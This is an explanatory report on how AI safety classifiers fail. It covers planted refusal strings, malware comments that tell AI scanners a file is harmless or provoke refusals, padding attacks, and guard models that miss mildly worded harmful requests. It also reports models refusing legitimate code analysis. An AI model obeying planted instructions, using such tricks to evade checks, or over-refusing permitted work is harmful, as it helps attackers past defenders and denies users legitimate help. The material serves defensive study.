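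The classifier didn't misjudge anything in this case. Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that Anthropic had published the string so developers could test how their software handles refusals. The episode is therefore good evidence of what a planted refusal can do to a victim, but not of how easily someone can cause one by fooling a classifier. Anthropic had stopped the string from triggering refusals by May 2026.

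*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written by the affected agent, describes the effects. The agent's scheduled sessions ended without an error message, much as they would have after a timeout or an ordinary bug. The logs recorded policy violations, so the search for the cause focused on the agent's own behavior instead of the page it was reading. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the refusal string was still in the stored history. It took twelve hours to find the cause, and the operator then had to clear the history as well as filter out the string.

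The method the editor used against the bot could also have stopped an agent doing legitimate work, and it required only the ability to post on a public page. Few people would call it censorship in this case, because the bot was breaking the site's rules.

### Attempts to silence people

The clearest attempts to silence people with an automated filter involve copyright. Social media companies scan videos for music that users have no right to post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that these filters are generally more sensitive to sound alone than to sound and picture together, because sound alone is easier to match. A filter can therefore block a video because of a song in the background, whatever the video shows.

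Some police officers in California seem to have played music in 2021 to trigger filters that would cut off live streams. Vice's *Is This Beverly Hills Cop Playing Sublime's 'Santeria' to Avoid Being Live-Streamed?* (2021) reports that a Beverly Hills sergeant learned that the activist Sennett Devermont was streaming their conversation on Instagram. The sergeant stopped answering questions and played a song on his phone for nearly a minute before speaking again. He did the same later that day, and another officer had played a Beatles song in an earlier encounter. None of the officers stated a motive, and the department said that its commanders hadn't recommended the practice.

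An Alameda County officer played a Taylor Swift song during a dispute with protesters and told them he knew the recording couldn't go on YouTube, according to KTVU's *Alameda County sheriff sergeant being investigated after he played Taylor Swift*.

Both attempts failed. Devermont posted a longer clip of the first encounter with the music intact. The Alameda County video was still on YouTube when EFF wrote about the case, and Vice reported that the sheriff's office had opened an investigation.

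The tactic may sometimes work despite these failures, because fewer people would see a recording that a filter had removed, and reporters would be less likely to hear about the officer's behavior. Music had already caused removals without anyone necessarily intending it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction from Lumen Database researchers cited by Vice* (2021), two researchers who study takedown requests had noticed social media sites repeatedly removing videos of Black Lives Matter protests because of music in them. They had predicted that police could use copyright in this way.

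There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone deliberately using an AI safety classifier to suppress another person's speech or hide information from the public. The nearest examples are the Wikipedia kill switch and malware containing text meant to make AI analysts refuse to examine it.

Other uses are plausible but hypothetical. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a business could suppress bad reviews, or that someone with a criminal record could keep it out of an AI system's answers. Olejnik points out that a company under audit could submit a document that stops an automated check before it finishes.

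The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. AI systems often decline to answer, so one more refusal attracts little attention, and a reader can't fact-check a refusal as they could a false answer. The company that runs a service has the best chance of discovering an attack, because it might find the same unfamiliar passage in its logs of refused requests from many users.

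## Text planted in files to steer AI analysis

Malware writers have tried to cause both kinds of error by planting text for AI systems to read. Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious files and report what the files do. The model has to read a file to judge it, so it also reads any text the malware writer has planted there. Some malware writers state that the file is harmless, hoping that the model will approve it. Others add text about weapons or another dangerous subject, hoping to trigger a refusal so that the model stops reading.

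The text usually sits in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. Adding it has almost no downside for the attacker, because the malware works the same way with or without it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security research group Cisco Talos, explains why it can work. A model that analyzes a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together. If it doesn't keep the two strictly apart, it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction.

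### How a refusal becomes a missed detection

An author who writes that a file is harmless needs the model to believe it. Refusal-triggering text doesn't have to convince the model of anything about the program, but it works only if the software around the model handles refusals badly:

1. A scanner extracts the text of a malicious file and sends it to a model, asking whether the file is dangerous.
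2. A safety classifier, which may be the model itself, reacts to the planted subject, and the system refuses. This is a wrongful block, because the analyst asked for nothing harmful.
3. The scanner looks for a warning in the reply and doesn't find one.
4. The scanner records "nothing found" and lets the file through. The safety classifier's wrongful block has become the scanner's wrongful pass.

The mistake is treating the absence of a warning as a clean result, which is easy to do because Anthropic's API, for example, returns a refusal as a successful response. A scanner that counted a refusal as no verdict could send the file to another check.

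Suppose a model recognizes 90 of every 100 malicious files that it reads. The authors then add text that makes it refuse 30 of the 100, regardless of how easy each file is to recognize. The model reads the other 70 and recognizes 63, so the scanner now misses 37 files instead of 10. In general, a model with recall r and refusal rate q on malicious files gives such a scanner a recall of

r × (1 − q).

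The model's ability to recognize malware hasn't changed. A test that left out refused files would still give a recall of 90%, so a developer could overlook the problem.

A refusal delays analysis even when the scanner handles it properly. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) argues that refusals can slow or halt an investigation run by AI agents, and that the attacker can use the time a human needs to step in. It also reports that, across 66 combinations of model and setting evaluated for security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. Security teams may therefore see refusals regularly without any planted text, which would make a deliberately triggered one harder to notice.

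The article's proposed remedy is to let each security team set its own safeguards and temporarily remove some of them under authorized circumstances. This would help with files like the ones described here, but model providers would have to trust that the people removing the safeguards were defenders.

### FRUITSHELL and the authors who copied it

The earliest malware of this kind that Fetterman identifies is FRUITSHELL, from 2025. It is a short script for PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, and it lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. In a two-line comment at the top, its author told AI systems that the script was harmless and falsely described it as a simple arithmetic program.

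ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* quotes Google researchers who had seen FRUITSHELL in real use and concluded that the comment was meant to get past AI-powered security systems. However, Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The script's author may therefore not have been a criminal, but criminals could use it too because it was publicly available.

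Other people then copied the comment. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, Fetterman found the comment word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so their writers had taken only the comment. The scripts ranged from simple ones to an advanced collection called ROZESHELL.

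The copying is good evidence that several malware authors expect AI systems to read their files. It is much weaker evidence that the comment works, because an author can paste in two lines without testing them. Exact copying also helps defenders, who can search for the known text.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early sample, whose author tried to make the model ignore its previous instructions. The sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component rather than finished malware, and the attempt failed against some of the models Check Point tested.

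### The Hades packages

In June 2026, planted text appeared in a much larger campaign. Attackers had put malicious packages on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download code. According to SC Media, the malware is named Hades because the online repositories it used for stolen data contained references to Greek mythology. The security company Socket first found 37 malicious releases of 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* then added 23 more. Counting related attacks on npm, a similar collection for JavaScript, the campaign had reached 471 releases.

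The malware steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and from the automated systems that build and publish software. With a stolen publishing key, the attackers can release more malicious packages, so one file that a scanner misses may lead to many others.

The main malicious file began with a long comment containing fake instructions to an AI system and material on subjects that models refuse to discuss. The harmful code came after the comment. Some scanners give a model the beginning of a file without marking it as untrusted. Socket warns that such a scanner could get a refusal or a premature verdict before the model reaches the malware.

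ESET's *GuardBreaker* notes that StepSecurity, another security company, found text in the same campaign that told any AI system to report the package as clean. The Hades attackers therefore tried to get the package approved in two ways. A scanner would approve it if the model obeyed the instruction, and a badly designed scanner would also approve it if the model refused.

Six of the newly found packages were for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched the same month, initially blocked most biology requests, so a programmer who got a refusal on one of these packages could easily have blamed ordinary over-blocking. There is no evidence that the attackers chose biology for this reason. Socket describes a different advantage: scientific packages often include compiled code that reviewers examine less closely, and the attackers hid their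 malware's trigger there.

Socket considers the planted text a practical trick against scanners that rely mainly on a language model, but not against other methods, such as searching for known patterns, examining the structure of the code, or watching what the program does when it runs. Socket's own AI scanner flagged one of the malicious packages, but that package didn't include the file with the planted comment, so the result doesn't show whether the comment would have affected the scanner.

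### GuardBreaker

Two months later, the security company ESET found refusal-triggering text in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in more malware. The group had added a comment containing a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

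*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that UAC-0099 usually targets the transportation and energy sectors. It has also passed access to its victims on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. GuardBreaker is therefore stronger evidence of serious hostile use than FRUITSHELL, which might have begun as a testing tool.

A human analyst would see at once that the request was unrelated to the rest of the script, but a classifier that had learned to treat the request's subject as a sign of harm might flag the whole file. The group didn't have to disguise the malware or make any claim about it.

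UAC-0099 had also written malware that checked whether common analysis programs were running on a computer. AI scanners seem to be another kind of tool that the group tries to avoid, but no public report seems to name a product that GuardBreaker defeated. Ukraine's national computer emergency team described the same malware chain in a July advisory, before ESET publicized the comment, so the comment evidently didn't keep the operation hidden.

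An attack that did defeat a scanner might never become public, though, since nobody would have a reason to look at the file again.

ESET's Juraj Janosik told Markovic that AI analysis needs support from other methods, such as monitoring a program's behavior and checking its reputation, and that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a more complex AI model. In the earlier example, planted text raised the number of malicious files missed from 10 to 37 in every 100. A second check that caught 80% of malicious files, and didn't depend on the model or the text, would reduce the 37 to about 7. Without planted text, the two checks would miss 2, so the text would still help attackers, but much less.

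ESET also describes an npm package whose author repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This padding attack works only if the scanner records "nothing found" for a file that the model hasn't finished reading, which is nearly the same flaw that GuardBreaker depends on. The padding attack doesn't require a safety classifier to make a mistake.

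### A fingerprinting script that models treated differently

*Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a script for browser fingerprinting, which distinguishes visitors to a website by small differences in how their devices behave. For example, a site can have the browser draw a hidden picture, which each device draws slightly differently. veritas, a researcher who studies such scripts, collected these pictures from 10,000 websites and traced an unusually attractive one to its source.

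The script's code was deliberately scrambled to make it hard to read. Some of its functions had names suggesting that they calculated lethal doses of poison. It also contained a passage in invisible characters. veritas decoded the passage and found fake instructions asking for help with cyberattacks, tax evasion, biological weapons and illegal drugs, followed by references to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Other parts of the script mentioned self-harm and Taiwanese independence. veritas thinks the political phrases were there to stop Chinese models, which often refuse to discuss these subjects.

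veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to unscramble the code and explained that the names seemed to be a trick to prevent AI analysis. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. Turning on an option called Daybreak Blue led to another block. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did the task when given the same prompt.

It is unclear why the explanation didn't help Astra. If the model itself refused, it treated the explanation as either unreliable or insufficient. If a separate classifier caused the block, the explanation may have had little effect, because it left all the alarming words in place. This script would probably trigger the topical first tier of OpenAI's monitor, but the second tier should then have cleared it, because unscrambling a web script doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

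It is also surprising that the Chinese model was the one that complied, given the political phrases. But veritas reports only one attempt with each setup, and the same model can respond differently to the same text. A Chinese company's own chatbot may also have filters that the bare model lacks. The case is good evidence that planted text can stop a leading model from analyzing a real script, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or which developer's models are most vulnerable.

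Part of the script looked like malware. Under certain conditions outside a browser, it would open files that often contain passwords and run commands that gather information about the computer. veritas describes this code as seemingly malicious, but it may have been another decoy. The published portion does nothing with the contents of the files it opens, and it tries to download a program from an address that works only inside a private network. A model could reasonably treat such code as suspicious even without the text about weapons, so the planted phrases may not be the only reason Astra refused.

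The rest of the script seems to have done ordinary fingerprinting. A company that sells bot protection has an obvious reason to hide how its detection works, and it might see refusal-triggering text as an easy way to do that. Finding such text in a file therefore suggests that the author wanted to stop AI systems from analyzing it, but not necessarily that the file is malicious.

### How often planted text works

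Fetterman made the broadest measurements, using 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. The Cisco Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) gives the same figure for the techniques in general. But Fetterman's summary limits it to the best ones, so typical planted text probably works less often.

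An average of 35% could arise in two ways. The text might fool every model at random about a third of the time. A scanner could then run the model three times and accept any warning, and all three runs would fail only about 4% of the time (0.35³). Or the text might fool a third of the models almost every time and the others almost never. Repeated runs would then be nearly useless, and the result would depend almost entirely on which model the scanner used. Cadieux reports that some authors tailor their text to specific models, which makes the second situation more plausible for those samples.

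The study can't show how common planted text is in malware as a whole, because Talos searched for files that contain it. Attackers also don't seem to rely on it alone, so they still have their usual methods if it fails. For example, MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families, also disables security programs by exploiting flawed drivers, the software that connects a computer to its hardware.

A smaller study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), found that some kinds of planted text had no effect. It examined whether website owners could make their code harder for AI systems to analyze. Guzmán Lorenzo added inert text to a harmless physics simulation, including misleading comments, legal threats and material about weapons of mass destruction, and gave the code to Claude Opus 4.6. In all seven tests, the model identified the additions as unused code or an attempt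 to manipulate it, and continued the analysis.

Seven tests are too few to establish the sharp contrast they suggest with Talos's 35%. Even if we treat them as repeats of a single test, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 0% to about 35%. But each test was a single exploratory run under a different condition, and only some involved weapons.

In an exploratory run from the same study, decoy functions resembling malware didn't make the model refuse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Guzmán Lorenzo later sent the same kind of file directly through Anthropic's API, the model refused all five times. The tests of inert weapons text also took place in Claude Code, so their results might have been different through the API.

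The repeated API tests suggest that Opus 4.6 reacted more to what the code did, and to how the request described the task, than to isolated alarming words:

| Material and request | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable functions that behave like malware | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Readable functions that behave like malware | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Harmless code with misleading names, ordinary request | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 |
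| The same code, request worded as a practical task | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 5 |
| The same code, request worded as a security task | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Misleading names plus malware-like functions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |

The result for security wording is the most troubling for anyone building a scanner, because asking a model to check a file for malware is a security task. The wording of an analyst's question could cause a wrongful block even if the file's author had planted nothing. The study counted refusals automatically by searching for expressions that included "malware" and "compromised", so it might have counted some clear warnings as refusals, although a warning would be a useful verdict from a scanner. But a manual check of ten responses agreed with the automatic count every time.

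Opus 4.6 also seemed to disregard alarming names. When a function had a name suggesting theft but only calculated a distance, the model identified it as physics code with a provocative name. Astra's refusal to analyze the fingerprinting script doesn't contradict this, because the two systems have different safeguards and the script combined alarming names with hidden instructions and suspicious code.

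### Misleading a model without a refusal

Guzmán Lorenzo's main finding suggests that less conspicuous text may sometimes be more effective. The researcher gave parts of a program plausible but wrong names, obfuscated the code, and asked Opus 4.6 to make it readable again. In a physics simulation, for example, a force that pushed objects apart was named as if it pulled them together. At least some of the wrong names survived in all 13 baseline runs, eight with the simulation and five with a route-finding program.

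The wrong names remained even when the prompt included a warning that they might be adversarial and an instruction to check each one against the code. In 15 of 17 runs with the physics simulation, the model described an operation correctly in a comment or explanation but kept a wrong name in the code itself. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these descriptions alone and knew which names were wrong, so that count is less reliable than the automatic ones.

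Changing the task worked much better than adding a warning. When the prompt asked for a new program instead of a cleaned-up version of the old one, one of the wrong names in the physics simulation remained in only one of five runs. None remained in the route-finding program. The new programs kept the parts of the algorithm that the study checked.

An analyst who skimmed the model's output for suspicious names could be misled by the wrong names it kept, and the log would contain no refusal to prompt a second look. But the study used harmless programs and mainly one model, so it didn't measure whether wrong names would make a scanner miss real malware. Names from a recognizably different subject, such as engineering terms in the physics program, were sometimes easier for the model to correct.

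### Planted text as a warning sign

Text meant to stop a scanner can also make a file easier to detect. Fetterman argues that such text must be in plain language for a model to understand it, so defenders can always detect it. Cadieux recommends being suspicious of any commands to an analysis system that appear inside a program. A comment claiming that a script is harmless arithmetic could then draw attention to a file that might otherwise have looked unremarkable.

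The fingerprinting script suggests that "always" is too strong. A simple word search would have missed its invisible passage unless the scanner decoded the characters first. A filter that looked only for commands would also have missed the script's alarming function names.

Harmless files can contain the same text as malicious ones. Security researchers quote it in reports, developers put it in test files to check their scanners, and a company may use it to protect legitimate code. A scanner that labeled every file containing this text as malware would also be relying on a shortcut, and it would probably block the reports that describe the attack.

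## Harmful requests passed because they are mildly worded

Because classifiers react to alarming words, they can stop an AI system from reading a file that contains text about nuclear weapons. They may also pass a harmful request that lacks such words. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is the most detailed study of this error. Sripad Karne of Columbia University changed only how openly a request states its aim and measured how a language model and the classifiers protecting it responded.

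### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test collections and prepared three versions of each. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it. One version is always the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, and real people may word such requests differently.

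Two language models checked that the three versions in each set made the same request, and 242 of the 647 sets needed more than one attempt. Two people then checked a sample of 100 sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

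Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle. Most of those 29 concerned biology, so the results provide little evidence about biology, the subject that companies guard most strictly.

The protected model, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, replied to every version eight times, and a version counted as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Seven classifiers classified the same requests: four guard models, two activation probes, and Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations on a request with its average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Each classifier's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot requests and stayed the same for all three wordings.

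### Answers rose as flags fell

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. The guard models flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. The last column shows how many requests each guard let through, out of the 344 that Gemma always refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer version.

| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Missed, of 344 |
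|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 77% | 15% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 89% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 74% | 59% | 153 |

Length can't explain this pattern, because the direct versions were the shortest and their flag rates fell in the middle. The verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard depended least on wording, but at this threshold 17% to 25% of them changed from one run to the next, so the table uses the majority verdict from three runs.

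AUROC hides most of this problem too. WildGuard's was 0.96 on indirect requests, yet it flagged only 54% of them.

The number of missed requests depends heavily on the threshold, but wording still matters. With thresholds that flagged 10% of ordinary requests, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Few services could accept blocking a tenth of their ordinary traffic. When Karne set the 1% threshold using a different collection of conversations, all four guards did worse, missing between 258 and 330.

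The results were similar with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 27 blunt requests and 482 indirect ones. The guards missed between 195 and 422 of the 470 requests that it answered only when they were worded more softly. Both protected models are open and fairly small, so we can't tell from these results how often the strongest commercial models would answer such requests.

### Requests the model would answer

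A guard prevents harm only when it stops a request that the model would otherwise have answered. If the model answers a share a of harmful requests, and the guard catches a share r₁ of those, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

a × (1 − r₁).

The guard's recall on the requests that the model refuses, r₂, doesn't appear in this formula. But it does appear in overall recall, which is

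a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

When a model would answer few of the harmful requests in a test, a guard's overall recall depends almost entirely on requests the model would have refused anyway. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 608 of the 647 blunt requests (94%). Gemma would have answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard flagged 6 of those. Of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, the guard flagged about 14.

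All seven classifiers did better on the indirect requests that Gemma refused than on those it answered:

| Classifier | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

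Differences between categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, don't account for the gap. Karne compared requests within eight categories, and in each one the four guards together caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered, by a factor of between 1.13 and 1.88. Severity might still explain the gap, because it can vary within a category. Gemma might answer the less serious requests, and the guards might rightly flag them less often.

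Flagging a request that the model would refuse still has some value. A model that refuses eight times may answer on the ninth attempt, and repeated flags can reveal a misused account. But overall recall overstates how much protection the guard adds, because it includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. Published safety figures often have the same problem. As *0%, 45%, or 99%* points out, they add the guard's blocks to the model's own refusals.

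### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Karne tested whether the indirect requests were mild enough that the model was right to answer them and the guard was right to pass them. The answers were graded against the original requests instead of the softer versions that produced them. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two people who read 200 of the answers were stricter. One found that 194 gave usable help with the original request, and the other found the same for all 198 they rated.

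These grades show that the softer wording got the same harmful help, but not that a guard could have recognized the aim from the indirect version alone. The people who checked the rewrites saw all three versions side by side, which makes an implied aim much easier to spot.

A follow-up study on robots, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), provides better evidence that guard models pass harmful requests when they are mildly worded. It kept an ordinary kitchen task the same and changed only the reason given for it. Some reasons were harmless, while the harmful ones were implied, stated as fact or announced bluntly. Three guard models flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt harmful reasons but only 0% to 6% of the implied ones. Human annotators recognized 82% of the implied ones as harmful. One of the two robot models carried out the task about 95% of the time whatever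 the reason, since it had no way to refuse.

The gap between people and guards is probably smaller than it appears here, because the annotators also labeled 10% of the harmless reasons as harmful, while the guards flagged none. When Karne and Balaji let the guards flag about 10% of harmless robot instructions, most guards stopped at least half of the implied cases. The harmful aim was therefore recognizable in most of the instructions, but catching it also meant more false alarms for both people and guards.

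### Why probes helped little

In Karne's tests, activation probes rarely caught harmful requests that text guards missed, though they could do so when a model internally represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. The two probes and Latent Guard missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, more than any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

Mildly worded harmful requests can get past a probe because they produce a weaker signal in the model's activations, and the signal was weakest on the requests that Gemma was willing to answer. Karne scored each request by how far Gemma's activations pointed toward those for known harmful examples, using the standard deviation of ordinary requests as the unit. Latent Guard flags anything above 2.1 on this scale. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Across 344 requests, the softer version that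 Gemma answered scored 3.8 lower on average than the blunt version.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with using the model's own refusal as the detector, which takes very little compute. They tested 38 ways of reading activations across 15 models on reworded requests. They set each probe's threshold so that the probe flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

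The results depended on where the probe read the activations. Just before the model began its reply, a probe caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. But probes at this position mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse, and part of their advantage arose because the automatic count missed refusals with unusual wording. At the end of the user's request, the activations were largely independent of that decision, but probes there caught fewer harmful requests than the refusals did. At that position, the original version of Latent Guard ranked harm less accurately than a simple word-counting classifier in all 15 models.

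### Why combining classifiers helped little

If two classifiers miss different requests, flagging whatever either one flags should reduce misses, but it will also raise more false alarms. In Karne's study, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and at the same false-alarm rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116.

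None of the 21 pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard when stricter thresholds held each pair to 1% in total. Averaging the two scores worked better for one pair, which missed 133 harmful requests. All seven classifiers combined missed 184 at the same 1%.

Karne concludes that the classifiers share a blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was small. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best pair missed 163 requests. If the two classifiers' misses had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed about 149, hardly better than the best single classifier. The larger problem was that all seven classifiers were weak on these requests, and sharing a limit on false alarms meant each classifier in a pair needed a stricter threshold for flagging.

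Misses can overlap much more than this. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested systems that approve or block the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were unrelated. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of the language models both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what unrelated errors would give.

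This suggests pairing different kinds of checks instead of adding a second language model, but such a pairing may not help much with mildly worded chat requests. Yang's rules look for patterns in the text of an action, and an indirect request may contain no suspicious pattern. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for.

Shared misses also do not prove that two classifiers rely on the same shortcut. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards under attack and found that much of the overlap in their misses arose because some harmful requests are harder for every safeguard to stop.

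### Changing the verdict without changing the text

The flag rates show that guards respond to wording, but a rewrite changes many things at once. Karne therefore kept the text the same and changed the activations inside Qwen3Guard directly, a technique called steering.

For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt version and on the indirect one. This gives a direction e, scaled to length 1, and an average distance s. For the other half, the experiment used the indirect versions that Gemma had answered and replaced each activation h in eight of the guard's layers with

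h + α × s × e.

Setting α to 1 moves the activations as far as rewriting the indirect request bluntly would on average. The table gives the share of requests the guard flagged. The other columns show the results of the same experiment with different directions.

| α | Explicitness | Explicitness without the harm direction | Explicitness of harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
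| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't just reacting to a disturbance. At full strength, most of the effect remained even without the part of the shift that points from harmless examples toward harmful ones (third column). The strongest evidence is in the fourth column, where the shift comes from 450 harmless requests in the same three wordings. That shift captures bluntness without any harmful content, yet it still raised the flag rate to 96%.

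This is good evidence that explicitness can cause Qwen3Guard's verdict, not just correlate with it. But Karne steered only one guard, and directions that the experiment didn't remove may also carry information about harm. The experiment also steered only harmful requests. It would be useful to know how many harmless requests the guard would flag under the same steering. If it flagged nearly all of them, it would be relying almost completely on explicitness.

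### Training on all three wordings

Karne then tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, and tested it on the other 197. Unlike consistency training, which only pulls the scores of paraphrases together, this fine-tuning also supplies the correct label. After each round, Karne reset the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary requests.

The second column of the table gives recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered. The third and fourth give false positives on indirectly worded harmless requests and on XSTest. The last gives average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources.

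| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest | Recall on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
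| The same, plus alarming but harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The 98% recall comes from the first version of the repair, which used all three wordings only for harmful requests. That guard also flagged about one in six harmless requests in indirect wording. Its training data contained indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had apparently learned a new shortcut, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm.

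Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data nearly eliminated those false positives but lowered recall to 89%. Without the training, Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the same requests, even when it was allowed to flag 10% of ordinary traffic.

The remaining problem is that the repair made the guard flag more harmless requests with alarming words. It flagged about 1 of the 250 in XSTest before the repair and about 24 after. Training on the harmful requests in their original wording had raised this number even more, so the three wordings didn't cause the increase. The harmless training data contained no such words, and the guard learned to treat them as a sign of harm.

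To address this, the last version in the table added 450 harmless requests with alarming words, again in three wordings, and a penalty for moving any harmless request's score away from the untouched guard's score. XSTest false positives halved to 12 of 250, still far more than before any training. Recall on requests that use persuasion, such as claims of authority, fell from 36% to 23%, which is still above the untouched guard's 8%.

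The training also worked on Llama Guard 3, but it raised false positives more. The model's recall on the answered requests rose from 5% to 99% with the harmful requests alone, and was about 90% in the two later versions. False positives on XSTest went from 1.6% to 29.6% once the harmless requests were included, and the last version only brought them down to 13.3%. A developer who used the recipe on another guard would have to measure the false positive rate again. Nobody has yet tried the recipe on activation probes, and all the tests used single messages in English.

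### Why harmless look-alikes backfired

Karne tried to reduce false positives by showing the guard 1,350 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from the over-refusal collection OR-Bench, along with the harmful requests in their original wording. Recall on the answered requests fell to 4%, from 24% for the untouched guard, while XSTest false positives fell only from 13.7% to 9.6%.

OR-Bench prompts approach an alarming subject indirectly, and all of them are labeled "safe". Mildly worded harmful requests are written in much the same style. The training data had no harmful examples of this kind, so the guard learned to treat the style as a sign that a prompt is safe.

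The harmful effects of the look-alikes were harder to notice when the training also included all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Recall on Karne's own test requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the 24 other sources fell from 55% to 44%, which cancelled the training's entire gain there. A developer who tested only on requests like those in the training data would have missed the drop.

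Another guard had the same problem when classifying a model's answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports an early experiment in which the developers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard had started to treat whole subjects as safe. The developers now pair every safe answer in their corrective training data with an unsafe one that responds to the same prompt in similar vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same approach for requests, with the same sensitive words in both safe and unsafe examples.

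Training a guard on matched examples can teach it a new shortcut if different models write the two sides. When Lenin and colleagues trained a guard this way, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. They think the gap arose partly because the guard had learned to tell the two models' writing apart.

The first version of Karne's repair may have had a similar flaw. A language model wrote most of its harmful examples, while all the harmless ones came from real users. Some of the 16% false positive rate on indirect wording could therefore come from the classifier reacting to the rewriting model's style. The later versions avoid this problem by including rewritten text under both labels.

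## Claims of profession, permission and purpose

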